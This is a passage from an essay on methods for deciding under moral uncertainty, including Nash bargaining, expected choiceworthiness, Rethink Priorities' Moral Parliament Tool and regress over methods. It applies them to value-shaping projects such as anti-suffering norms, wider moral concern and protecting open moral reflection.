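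Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, the chooser should consider a plan for their whole life, which is as impractical here as it was for a parliament. A usable method should give roughly the same answer when applied to smaller decisions, but bargaining doesn't. MEC does when the issues are separate. Taking the scores at face value, letting the two die scores 19 points higher than killing the one under common-sense morality, and only 1 point lower under utilitarianism. In the decision about money, extinction-risk work scores 19 points higher than helping homeless people under utilitarianism, and 1 point lower under common-sense morality. Averaging on each question separately gives the same pair of choices as averaging over all four combinations. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that MEC loses this advantage if it normalises the theories' scores afresh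 for each decision.

Their main reply is that there is a principled way to choose the size of the decision. The options should be the plans that the chooser can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, so the joint answer is the right one. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the method never requires one. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this view decisionism, and admit that its details depend on what it takes to be able to decide something.

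Plant is less troubled, and gives the example of a student who has 40% credence in a theory that prioritizes reducing existential risk and 60% in one that prioritizes reducing poverty. The student has to choose a career and decide where to donate. Splitting a career 40/60 between two fields would probably mean failing at both, so the theories' representatives would do better to negotiate over work and money together. They might agree on a career in one field and larger donations to the other. Plant does not count the need for such bargains against the method, because planning a life is complicated even without moral doubts.

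Lloyd lets representatives make contracts about future decisions. In his example, a chooser with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now on goods D or E, and will later have 100 more to spend on E or F. The first theory's score is 10d + 2e + f and the second's is d + 2e + 10f, where d, e and f are the total amounts spent on each good. If each representative spends half the budget each time, both theories score 750. If they instead agree that each will control the whole budget when its theory has more at stake, the first spends all 100 units on D now, the second spends all 100 on F later, and both theories score 1,100.

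Such contracts become awkward if the chooser's credences change before the second payment. Lloyd thinks the chooser should not remain bound by a theory they no longer believe, so at each decision the chooser works out which contracts the representatives would have made if the chooser's credences and evidence had always been what they are now. But the representatives in Lloyd's model believe that every future contract will hold, so they give things up now in return for promises that a change in the chooser's credences may cancel. This matters little for most decisions, but a great deal when one of the projects on offer is a campaign that may change the chooser's mind, because a representative could escape its own promises by supporting the campaign.

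Decisionism also has the same difficulty with lasting value changes as a parliament. A funder can't decide now what institutions influenced by a campaign will do in 2100, so the representatives can't trade over those decisions, even though those decisions may offer most of the room for compromise.

Defenders of bargaining also have to explain why anyone would pay to learn more about ethics, since each representative is already certain that its theory is true. Plant worries about a philanthropist who is 40% confident in one theory and 60% in another, and who expects study to bring both to 50%. The first theory's representative would gain money from the study and the second's would lose it. But as with Susan's letter, someone who expects to end up at 50% should already be at 50%.

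Lloyd's answer uses an infallible oracle. A chooser with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend. A compromise good scores 9 per unit on both theories, and each theory's favourite good scores 10 on that theory and −10 on the other. Without the oracle, the representatives agree to spend everything on the compromise, which scores 900 on both theories. Each representative expects the oracle to confirm its own theory, so that the whole budget goes to its favourite good and scores 1,000. Both would therefore give up as much as 100 points to consult the oracle. Consulting it is also worth 100 points under MEC. Representatives might support open moral reflection for the same reason, each confident that careful argument will prove its theory right.

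### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

The formula's liking for compromise has an odd source. Choosing the option with the largest product is the same as choosing the one with the largest value of

Σ pᵢ × log(CWᵢ(a) − dᵢ).

The logarithm rises ever more slowly, so a gain counts for more for a theory that has done badly than for one that has done well. This is why bargaining can recommend dividing a donation between poverty and animal welfare when returns are constant and MEC would pick one of them. But the formula accounts for uncertainty about facts before it takes the logarithm, by averaging each theory's scores over what might happen.

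Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two acts and two equally likely states of the world. The first act scores 2 and 1 on the two theories in one state, and 1 and 2 in the other. The second scores 2 and 1 in both. With equal credences and a disagreement point of 0, the first act has an expected score of 1.5 on each theory and a product of 1.5. The second has expected scores of 2 and 1, and a product of about 1.41. Bargaining ranks the first act higher because neither theory has a low expected score, even though both acts score 2 on one theory and 1 on the other in each state.

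So someone who splits a donation 60/40 could equally well toss a weighted coin and give everything to the winner. Every theory has the same expected score either way, so the product is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin, and conclude that the wish to split doesn't support the Nash rule after all. Lloyd isn't sure he shares their intuition. One could also defend the coin because if thousands of donors each tossed one, their combined donations would be split anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this defence uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, which should be dealt with later.

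For value changes, the equivalence is harder to accept. The 84/16 bargain could mean spending 84% of the budget on open reflection and 16% on maximising values, or a 16% chance of spending the whole budget on maximising values. If that campaign succeeds, its values may last for centuries, and there won't be thousands of other societies where the lottery went the other way. Under the rule, the two plans are still equally good. Anyone who prefers to split the budget needs a further reason, such as diminishing returns as a campaign grows or a dislike of gambling with the long-run future. MEC could also account for diminishing returns.

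### When a small credence still wins

Because the size of a theory's scores has no effect, bargaining seems well protected against fanaticism. Plant imagines a donor who learns of an Against Hell Foundation that reliably converts people to a religion according to which saving a soul is incomparably more valuable than saving a life. The donor has almost no credence in the religion. MEC could give the foundation all the money, while internal bargaining gives it a trivial share.

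The protection isn't complete. Suppose theory 1 favours option A, and theory 2, in which the chooser has very little credence, favours option B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if these two and mixtures of them are the only options, the Nash rule picks B outright when

p₂/p₁ > [(CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) / (CW₁(B) − d₁)] × [(CW₂(B) − d₂) / (CW₂(B) − CW₂(A))].

Suppose theory 1 has 99% credence and gives option A a score of 1 and option B a score of 0, while theory 2 has 1% credence and gives A 0 and B 1. If the disagreement point scores −100 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, the left side is 1/99 and the right side is 1/100, so B wins. Breakdown would be so bad on theory 1 that its representative concedes everything else to avoid it. That would be unsurprising in an ordinary negotiation, but it is a strange reason to follow a theory one thinks is 99% likely to be false. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt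 say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, partly because it is unclear what the disagreement point is.

Measuring gains from each theory's worst score leads to the same result more simply when the options can't be mixed. The fourth theory from the discussion of fanaticism has 1% credence and gives wider moral concern a score of 10,000 and everything else 0. Adding it to the running example leaves every project except wider concern with a gain of zero on that theory, and therefore a product of zero. Wider concern wins, and would still win if the fourth theory had a credence of one in a million. If the chooser can divide the budget, the fourth theory no longer has this veto. The best bargain gives about 97% to open reflection and 3% to wider concern, and would be the same if the fourth theory's score for wider concern were 10 instead of 10,000.

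A theory on which all outcomes are equally good causes a worse problem. No option has any gain on such a theory, so every product is zero and the rule can't choose. Greaves lists this as an open problem and says it suggests a difference between bargaining and moral uncertainty. In real bargaining, a negotiator who doesn't care about the outcome makes agreement easier. Leaving the indifferent theory out would fix this, but a theory that is almost indifferent would stay in with its full exponent.

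In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one form of MEC, the kind that normalises scores by a feature such as their variance. Their main reasons were the coin toss and the problem of small worlds, and they thought fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree. In the version published in 2024, they leave open which method is better.

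Plant tentatively prefers bargaining, in large part because of concerns about fanaticism. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives with the certainty of converting someone to a religion. The religion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and if it is true, a conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. He finds the first gamble reasonable and the second a mistake, because the lives would certainly be worth saving, whereas the donor thinks the conversion is almost certainly worthless. Defenders of MEC would say that both gambles have the same expected value and that the intuition needs a better explanation.

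Plant concludes that under MEC, even a small credence in total utilitarianism may commit a donor to spending everything on the long-run future, whereas under internal bargaining, a donor with 20% credence in views that prioritise it would spend about a fifth. Internal bargaining limits each theory's share of the budget, but it also guarantees that share. In the running example, spreading maximising values starts with 30% of the budget, although the chooser thinks it 70% likely to do harm, and the other representatives must offer something in return before any of that money goes elsewhere.

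## What a working moral parliament recommended

In July 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, a website that applies most of the methods described so far to one set of projects. Users choose the worldviews they find plausible, set their credence in each, and pick a method for dividing a budget. Each worldview combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk.

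### How the tool builds a score

Users don't type in a worldview's score for each project. The tool calculates it from a description of the worldview and a description of the project, so a worldview's standards are the same for every project. The worldview's description consists of weights, normally between 0 (no importance) and 1 (full importance), on five things:

- beneficiaries, such as humans, birds and mammals, fish or shrimp
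- population, meaning whether those who benefit are alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the further future
- type of effect, meaning creating good things or preventing bad ones
- type of value, such as pleasure and pain, flourishing, or justice
- risk, meaning how much extra weight to put on bad or unlikely outcomes

The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, gives weight to justice but not to pleasure and pain, and is highly risk-averse.

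A project's description covers the share of its benefits in each category, its scale and its risk profile. Scale is the value the project would create if it succeeded, according to someone who fully valued everything it did. The risk profile gives the chances that the project achieves nothing, does far better than expected or backfires.

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a later version of the tool that leaves out risk and uses six dimensions suited to health. The paper includes enough numbers to calculate a score by hand. One of its hypothetical projects is a campaign to change laws that allow girls to marry young. The table compares the campaign's scores on a utilitarian view and on a capabilities view, which aims to give everyone the freedom and resources to flourish.

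| Dimension | Where the campaign's benefits fall | Capabilities view | Utilitarian view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly off people are | 40% to the worst-off 1%, 40% to the next 9%, 20% to the rest | 0.90 | 1 |
| Time | 20% present, 80% future | 1 | 1 |
| Kind of change | All systemic | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 90% children, 10% adults | 0.99 | 0.478 |
| Saving or improving lives | 10% saving, 90% improving | 0.97 | 1 |
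| Autonomy or well-being | 80% autonomy, 20% well-being | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| **Product** | | **0.74** | **0.10** |

Each factor averages the worldview's weights according to where the benefits fall. The capabilities view gives children a weight of 1 and adults 0.9, for instance, so its factor for age is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The score is the product of the six factors and the scale, which is the same for every project in this version and set to 1 here. (Clatterbuck and colleagues call the dimensions additive. But multiplying their numbers reproduces a result they report for a set of COVID-19 projects, where MEC gives everything to vaccine research, and adding them would put vaccination outreach ahead of it.)

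By the same calculation, emergency obstetric clinics score 0.30 on the capabilities view and 0.71 on the utilitarian view, so the two views rank the projects in opposite orders. The campaign scores low on the utilitarian view mainly because its description puts 80% of the benefits under autonomy, which that view gives no weight. A real utilitarian would ask how much better the girls' lives would go. Putting 80% under well-being instead would have made the utilitarian score four times as high.

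The weights also determine how the theories compare in scale, although no argument is given for that comparison. In the COVID-19 case, the highest score is about 0.67 on the utilitarian view and about 0.21 on the libertarian view. The libertarian score is lower because that view gives only partial weight to more of the categories. Nobody has claimed that less is at stake if libertarianism is true, yet MEC gives the utilitarian delegates more influence than the libertarian ones as a result. If all six worldviews in that parliament had equal ranges, the money would go to vaccination outreach instead of vaccine research.

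### A parliament modelled on effective altruism

Rethink Priorities also used the tool to model the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with deontology (views based on duties and prohibitions) and 9.5% with something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which counts only the avoidance of suffering.

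Utilitarians of various kinds accordingly got two thirds of the seats, and a quarter of those went to negative utilitarians. The two largest groups of delegates represented views that value present and future individuals equally. The remaining third went to views further from standard utilitarianism, including a large egalitarian group meant to represent people who focus mainly on the treatment of animals. Including this group assigns seats partly by which causes people support, so the parliament's support for animal projects is less informative.

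The parliament had nine hypothetical projects to choose from:

- global health and development: treating tuberculosis, direct cash transfers, and a campaign for the just treatment of humans
- animal welfare: lawyers for chickens, shrimp welfare, and a project called Happier Animals Now
- global catastrophic risk: pandemic prevention, AI safety, and the Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of existential threats

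| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mostly large-scale projects on catastrophic risk |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Everything to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across all three areas, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | A very wide spread |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as the moral marketplace |

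Part of the contrast in the table comes from what the delegates vote on. In ranked-choice voting, they rank individual projects, and the one with the fewest first-place votes drops out each round until a project has a majority. This method selects a single project, so it could not have recommended splitting the budget among several. In approval voting, delegates vote on whole budgets. According to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, they approve any budget that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one.

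This threshold favours mixed budgets. By default, the tool assumes diminishing returns, with value rising as the square root of the money. Suppose, for example, that the square root applies to each project's share of the budget, and that project X scores 2 and project Y scores 1 under one worldview, with the scores reversed under another. The first worldview's ideal budget gives 80% to X and 20% to Y. An even split is worth about 95% of the ideal under either worldview, so both groups of delegates approve it. Giving everything to X is worth 89% of the ideal under the first worldview but only 45% under the second, so only the first group approves. The 80% approval threshold is a default that users can change. At 100%, each delegate would vote only for their ideal budget.

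In the tool, Nash bargaining gives results close to those of the moral marketplace, which is its disagreement point, because the tool finds few bargains. Two worldviews with $100 each might agree to give $200 to a project that is second best for both, but as a rule of thumb, they both gain only if each considers the project at least half as good as its favourite. The tool also can't model deals over time. Rethink Priorities thinks that wagers, in which worldviews agree to shift money depending on how the world turns out, might be among the most common bargains in a fuller model.

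Diminishing returns explain some of the spreading, but Rethink Priorities reports the same general pattern without them. The test therefore shows only that changing the method can move the budget from one or two projects to most of the list, even with the same delegates, projects and factual assumptions. It isn't evidence that shrimp welfare or AI safety deserves the money, because the projects are hypothetical and Rethink Priorities chose default scales that made the worldviews' rankings look intuitive. The survey is also a rough guide to allocating seats, since it asked people which view they identified with most, not how confident they were in it.

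### The Cassandra Fund

Of the nine projects, the Cassandra Fund is the closest to a value-shaping intervention. It tries to make the public care more about existential threats so that governments pass safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than 10 times that of shrimp welfare, but it does not rank first under any worldview. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it does badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

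Rethink Priorities then raised the fund's scale tenfold. Many more worldviews now strongly favoured it, as did MEC and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still did not.

The change affected the Nash bargaining result because it raised one project's score relative to the others on the same theory. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten would have made no difference. When more worldviews rank the fund first, their shares of the budget go to it, and bargaining starts from that allocation.

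Approval voting reacts differently because a delegate can only approve or disapprove. Suppose the only alternative to the fund is a project that scores 2 on every worldview, and returns diminish as before. A worldview that scores the fund at 1 would approve a budget that gives the fund half the money, and would also approve one that gives it nothing. If its score for the fund rises to 10, it approves only if the fund gets at least about 45%. A worldview that sees no value in the fund approves only if the fund gets 36% or less. The two worldviews could agree on many budgets before the change, but they can't agree on any after it. Raising the stakes on one theory makes its delegates approve fewer budgets without giving them more votes. Rethink Priorities notes that approval voting tends to punish fanatical theories for this reason.

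The test shows how the methods respond to a larger stake, but the tenfold increase is an assumption about facts nobody knows. Rethink Priorities points out that the scale depends on how long and how good the future would be, and on whether the fund should get credit for all of it or only for the difference it made. This last question is about contingency, which the tool combines with significance and persistence in a single number. The fund's risk profile matters just as much as its scale. If the fund had no downside and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews would rank it first even at a fairly modest scale.

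Rethink Priorities concludes that, given the worldviews popular among effective altruists, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral uncertainty. This is plausible for projects that are either good or unimportant on every worldview. If a value change is good on some worldviews and bad on others, scaling it up increases the disagreement as well as the benefit. The Cassandra Fund doesn't test that case, because the tool scores it as a survival project, in which public concern is only a means of preventing a catastrophe.

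### Could the tool score a value change?

The tool could represent some of the disagreement if the user described a project as having several effects, which it allows. In the running example, spreading maximising values scored 100, −40 and −6 on the three theories. Those scores would follow if the project added happiness worth 140 and suffering worth 40. Under a total-welfare view with a weight of 1 on both, the score is 140 − 40 = 100. Under a suffering-focused view with a weight of 0 on happiness and 1 on suffering, it is −40. Under a common-sense view with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, it is 14 − 20 = −6.

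The other projects don't fit as neatly. Anti-suffering norms scored −20 and 50 on the first two theories, which implies a loss of 70 in happiness and a gain of 50 from less suffering. The common-sense weights would then give them 18, but they scored 2 in the running example. To keep that score, the user would need to add another dimension, such as who benefits or whether the project respects people's traditions. The tool usefully requires users to find a set of weights that explains all the scores together, whereas in a table filled in by hand they can give a theory whatever score seems right for each project.

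Views built on prohibitions are harder to include. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a large amount from a project's value does not fully capture an absolute ban on violating rights. Rethink Priorities adds that deontologists may care more about what is permissible than about how good it is, and may behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament. Such a view might forbid a campaign that manipulates people, but the tool would only lower the campaign's score.

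In 2025, Rethink Priorities extended the tool so that users could define their own worldviews, projects and dimensions in a spreadsheet. The closest application to value-shaping is Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, about how effective altruists should recruit people and influence what they work on. It has four worldviews:

- Mass Movement wants many members working on a range of causes.
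- AI Elites wants fewer but highly committed members, mostly working on AI safety, and tolerates risk.
- Broad Elite wants highly committed members working on many causes.
- Mainstream Philanthropy wants to appeal to ordinary donors and avoids risk.

The five hypothetical projects are AI safety videos, an advertising campaign for a giving pledge, student groups at elite universities, fellowships for people moving into AI safety, and work with the press. Most of these try to change what people care about and act on. The model assumes all five have similar scales, which Rethink Priorities calls unrealistic, and the results are sensitive to that assumption. Rethink Priorities offers the model as a template and doesn't endorse its conclusions.

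Even with better numbers, a funder of value changes could not use this parliament to judge whether the world would be better if more people held a movement's values. Its worldviews are mostly views about strategy, and under them a project's score depends on the size, commitment and interests of the movement it would produce. To make that judgment, the user would have to add moral theories that disagree about the movement's values and estimate what its new members would go on to do.

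Rethink Priorities' separate model of the long-run future had a similar gap. It measured the benefit of reducing extinction risk but held fixed how the future's value changes over time. The future work listed in Rethink Priorities (2024) includes a model of interventions that improve that trajectory.

### Uncertainty about the method

In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, ran the same tool's methods on several sets of credences, including one divided equally among all the tool's theories. With the same credences and facts, the choice of method could send 75% or more of the budget to any of the three cause areas, and in some cases nearly all of it. In another run, with only consequentialist theories, he added a tenth project, on reducing the worst methods of pest control. Adding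 it changed the Borda rule's recommendation substantially and the other methods' recommendations slightly.

Davis argues that the evidence for any one method is weak. Philosophers mostly defend a method by showing that its rivals have implausible results, but every method has implausible results, and people disagree about which ones rule a method out, including whether fanaticism does. Davis thinks a good philosophical argument for MEC is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial in social science, which effective altruists rarely trust on its own.

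Choosing a method also leaves many details open. Someone who adopts MEC still has to decide how to compare theories and what to do with extreme scores. Approval voting needs a threshold, and there is no natural choice for it. Bargaining requires deciding how stubborn the representatives are, and whether to treat one who refuses every compromise as a tough negotiator or to exclude them, as real parliaments exclude terrorists.

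*Metanormative Methods* likewise finds that uncertainty about methods seems no less severe than uncertainty about morality. One response is to ask what the method is for. In Rethink Priorities' *AMA* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, one of the researchers behind the tool, said that for her the choice depends on what kind of community effective altruists want to be, and on which democratic ideals, if any, should govern its decisions. This approach is promising for a group, because its members can reasonably claim shares of a common budget, and that supports using a marketplace or bargaining. It helps a single donor less, because moral theories have no obvious claim to a share of the donor's budget.

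Rethink Priorities has also proposed testing the methods on simple cases where people are fairly confident about the best decision. Such tests could rule out a method that gives absurd answers. They would be less useful for value changes, because confidence about which value change is better usually comes from a moral theory, and someone with a different theory would disagree about the correct answer.

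Another option is to give each method a credence, as the tool does with moral theories. Rethink Priorities does this in its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, which pools donations and divides them among other charitable funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, six methods each allocate the whole budget, and the fund averages the six allocations, weighted by its credence in each method. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that it prioritizes bargaining methods so that no extreme view can take over the budget. The fund's model leaves out flow-through effects (indirect or later consequences), so it would exclude most of the value of a lasting change in values.

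Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example with real funds. A donor with $10 million has 20% credence in a worldview that counts the far future and takes expected values at face value, and 80% in one that heavily discounts the most optimistic outcomes. MEC gives all the money to a biosecurity fund because its score under the first worldview is about 10³¹. Splitting the budget by credence gives that fund $2 million and the global health charity GiveWell $8 million.

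Suppose the donor has 60% credence in MEC and 40% in splitting. Averaging the two allocations gives the biosecurity fund 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = $6.8 million. But averaging is itself a method, in effect the moral marketplace applied to methods rather than theories. The donor could instead follow the method they find most credible, as My Favourite Theory does with theories, and give the fund all $10 million. A donor evenly divided between these two ways of combining methods might average again and give $8.4 million, but the same doubt applies to that average.

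This regress has no obvious end, so the donor has to stop somewhere without further justification. Davis takes the uncertainty as evidence for diversifying, though he doesn't argue for this at length. Averaging the allocations leads fairly directly to diversifying, but comparing the stakes doesn't, because plain MEC will then tend to win, as it did against the version with a ceiling on scores.

The regress is still less damaging than it looks. However many times the donor averages, the biosecurity fund gets between $2 million and $10 million, because an average can't fall outside the range of its inputs. That range is too wide to help much here, but it narrows as the methods' recommendations get closer. If all the methods recommend the same project, the donor doesn't need to know which method is right.

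## Which value changes score well across theories

In the running example, protecting open moral reflection ranks first under most of the methods and second when MEC uses the raw scores. But the scores are invented, and open reflection does well because its score is positive under every theory. Whether a real value change deserves positive scores throughout depends on which theories it would do badly under, and on how sure anyone can be that each score is positive or negative.

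### Promoting one specific theory

Spreading maximising values scores well on one theory and badly on the other two, and only MEC at face value favours it. The best-known argument for such projects doesn't use moral uncertainty. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) argues that people who want to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, should promote that goal instead of working to prevent extinction. His reasons are that fewer people are promoting it and that values seem easier to change.

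On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik puts this as a formula. Let P be the probability that humans colonise space, N the number of people competing to shape the future, and U the number of them who want utilitronium. If other futures are worth almost nothing to these supporters, and every competitor has the same chance of deciding the outcome, the future is worth P × U/N to them. Work on extinction raises P and advocacy raises U, so whichever achieves the larger percentage increase adds more value. Tomasik guesses that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to raise P by 0.1%, while a similar one might raise U by 1%, 5% or 10%. Advocacy has this advantage only while supporters are rare. If 50 million of 500 million competitors were already supporters, 50,000 converts would raise U by just 0.1%.

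The formula does not require utilitronium to be good. Tomasik applies the same reasoning to egoism, religious conversion and a future full of cheesecake. If everybody followed it, each group would fund its own campaign, and rival campaigns would partly undo each other. In a later note on the same page, he disagrees with his essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He still thinks people should welcome arguments that help them discover what they care about, but he thinks pure self-promotion wastes resources that could go to mutually beneficial projects.

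Tomasik credits this change of mind to Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013), which argues that changing long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Christiano also worries that contests over values are zero-sum. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites and that nobody wants to minimise total welfare. That is true, but two groups can compete for the same galaxy without wanting opposite things, and then a convert for one is a loss for the other.

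Even someone certain of a theory may have better options than promoting it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the argument that if nobody else will come to share one's values, one should seek power. Someone who increases their share of all power a hundredfold from one billionth might raise the value of the future by a millionth of what total control would achieve. If people's values do tend to converge under good conditions, raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand is worth about as much, and Forethought expects a dedicated person to do better. The comparison favours cooperative work only if convergence is reasonably likely.

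### Anti-suffering norms

Anti-suffering norms gain 50 points on the suffering-focused view and 2 on the common-sense view, and lose 20 on the total-welfare view. They rank second under equal range, equal variance and the Borda rule, but fourth under MEC at face value. How much they lose on the total-welfare view depends on how strict they are.

Baumann, who holds a suffering-focused view, suggests that fairly little concern for suffering might be enough to prevent much of it. Societies adopt basic welfare laws and stun animals before slaughter although most people care little about farm animals, and these measures prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If the first steps require so little concern, they need not reduce happiness much.

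Suppose the campaign in the example has a modest part that scores 10, 30 and 3 on the three theories, and a strict part that scores −30, 20 and −1. These add up to the campaign's original scores. The modest part alone scores above zero on every theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is 10.5, compared with 5 for the whole campaign. If the ranges stay the same, it scores 0.22 under equal range, compared with 0.14 for the whole campaign. A donor who cared only about suffering would still want to add the strict part.

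The case for strictness depends on how bad the worst futures are. Anthis and Paez imagine a choice whether to create a world with a 99% chance that every life in it is far better than the happiest human life so far, and a 1% chance that every life is far worse than the worst. Many people would create it. After picturing the bad outcome vividly, some may accept a risk of no more than 0.1% or 0.01%, and anyone who thinks that only suffering counts would accept none. Anthis and Paez conclude that people who reject these views should still be less optimistic the more credible they find them.

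How much to temper it depends on the common scale. Suppose a chooser has 80% credence that the bad outcome is as bad as the good one is good, and 20% credence that it is 1,000 times as bad. If the good outcome is worth 1 on both theories, creating the world has an expected choiceworthiness of

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × (0.99 − 10) ≈ −1.0,

so the chooser should refuse. If instead the bad outcome is worth −1 on both, the average is about 0.78 and the chooser should accept. The credences and the facts are the same in both calculations.

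### Wider moral concern

Anthis and Paez defend wider moral concern explicitly as a policy for people who are uncertain about ethics. They endorse MEC for theories that allow comparisons, and think following it means extending concern to all sentient beings.

Anthis and Paez consider the objection that a moral circle can grow too far. Suppose a community used to share its resources among beings with some property P, and now shares them among many more. The original members end up much worse off, which is a serious wrong if only beings with P had a claim to those resources. Anthis and Paez reply that their argument assumes only that sentience gives a being some moral weight and gives others strong reasons not to harm it seriously. Someone can accept this and still think that humans matter more, or that ecosystems matter too.

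Anthis and Paez also expect mistakes of exclusion to be worse than mistakes of inclusion, because history contains far more of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks. As Forethought notes about moral progress in general, today's values are a product of the history they are used to judge, so we should expect the past to seem worse by those values. Anthis and Paez also mention that some societies now care less about dead ancestors and supernatural beings. Anyone who thinks the earlier concern was misplaced has to count it as a mistake of inclusion.

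The sign of the suffering-focused score is also uncertain, given Tomasik's worry about preserved habitats. Anthis and Paez accept that preserving nature and helping the animals in it may be incompatible. If the suffering-focused score falls to −10, the expected choiceworthiness of wider concern drops from 13 to 9. Under equal range, it drops from 0.04 to just below zero. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* makes the general point that attempts to include a neglected class of beings can backfire and may be neutral or harmful on balance.

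Contingency counts in the project's favour. Forethought observes that excluded groups of people won concern partly by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do, and that designers could create digital minds that never complain. Wider concern may therefore depend more on deliberate effort than earlier changes did, though higher contingency also makes the loss larger on the common-sense view. Good opportunities may also be scarce. In *Promoting positive values*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends this work only sometimes, because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

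### Does open reflection deserve its score?

Protecting open reflection looks good on every theory if the people who hold each one expect careful argument to support it. But if the theories conflict and reflection ends in agreement, at most one of these groups can be right. Someone who expects reflection to lead people away from a theory should give protecting reflection a lower score on that theory.

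In the table, open reflection scores 6 on the common-sense view. Suppose this figure combines a 90% chance that a reflective society stays broadly human-centred, worth 10, with a 10% chance that it abandons human-centred values, worth −30. If the second chance is really 25%, the score is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−30) = 0. The other scores stay as they were. The results are:

| Method | With a score of 6 | With a score of 0 |
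|---|---|---|
| MEC at face value | Maximising values first; open reflection second with 15 | Maximising values first; open reflection third with 12, behind wider concern with 13 |
| Equal range | Open reflection | Anti-suffering norms, by 0.19 to 0.11 |
| Equal variance | Open reflection | Anti-suffering norms, by 0.57 to 0.32 |
| My Favourite Theory | Open reflection | Anti-suffering norms |
| Parliament, without deals | Open reflection, with 50 votes | Anti-suffering norms, with 70 votes |
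| Bargaining from each theory's worst score | Open reflection | Open reflection |
| Bargaining from doing nothing | Open reflection | About 60% to open reflection and 40% to anti-suffering norms |

Under equal range, open reflection loses its lead once the chance of abandonment passes about 22%. It does better when the theories' representatives can make deals. All three groups in the parliament would prefer a 75% chance of open reflection and a 25% chance of anti-suffering norms to the lottery they would face without a deal.

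People with common-sense values have some reason to expect a high chance that society will abandon those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth. These arguments work like discovering that someone slipped you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Philosophers have aimed such arguments at self-interest, the wish for retribution and the preference for one's own species. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think universal benevolence survives them. A reflective society that accepted both the arguments and this exception would move from the common-sense view towards something like the total-welfare view.

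Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, and that AI systems might change their values in response to them whether or not they are sound. A defender of common sense who thinks the arguments are bad therefore also has reason to worry that a society committed to following arguments might accept them anyway.

Reflection might also lead people to many different values. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone ten metres. They are still close together, but that is little evidence that they will be after 100 miles. People with different values agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose, and they may stop agreeing when technology lets each group pursue exactly what it values. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on which experiences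 are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If moral truths exist, people might learn them and not care. These problems count against open reflection's high score on the total-welfare view too, since the future might never get near what that view recommends.

Making institutions' decisions reversible shortens the life of good and bad changes alike, so by itself it isn't necessarily safer. Spreading maximising values, for example, adds 30 points to the average through the total-welfare view and loses 11 through the other two, which gives an expected choiceworthiness of 19. If later generations reversed half of all such changes at random, that would fall to 9.5. Reversibility would raise the average only if people were at least 2.7 times as likely to reverse the change when it is bad as when it is good. Its value therefore depends on whether later decisions are better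 informed, and hence on how far to trust reflection.

### Openness as a partisan value

Some critics doubt that a commitment to openness is neutral. MacAskill hopes that the values guiding the future will be open-minded and morally exploratory. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that this is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would mean at least tolerating close-minded and morally risk-averse views. He draws on the political philosopher Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people's basic interest is in not being forced to act against their conscience, and that this doesn't give them an interest in choosing their own ends. Schliesser adds that a movement promoting exploratory values partly legislates for humanity without anyone's consent, and he predicts indignation and political resistance.

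A religious community, for instance, might happily live beside neighbours who question everything but object to schools that teach its children to treat every commitment as provisional. On its theory, open reflection could be the worst project on the list. If a chooser adds a theory like this to the running example, one on which the other projects are all equally good, then under equal range a credence of about 18% in it is enough to put anti-suffering norms ahead of open reflection.

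The defender of openness can reply by proposing only to protect people's freedom to reconsider their values, without urging them to do it. A close-minded community can accept this more easily. But this narrower project would probably also achieve less by the standards of theories whose aims reflection might advance.

### Handing decisions to reflective AI systems

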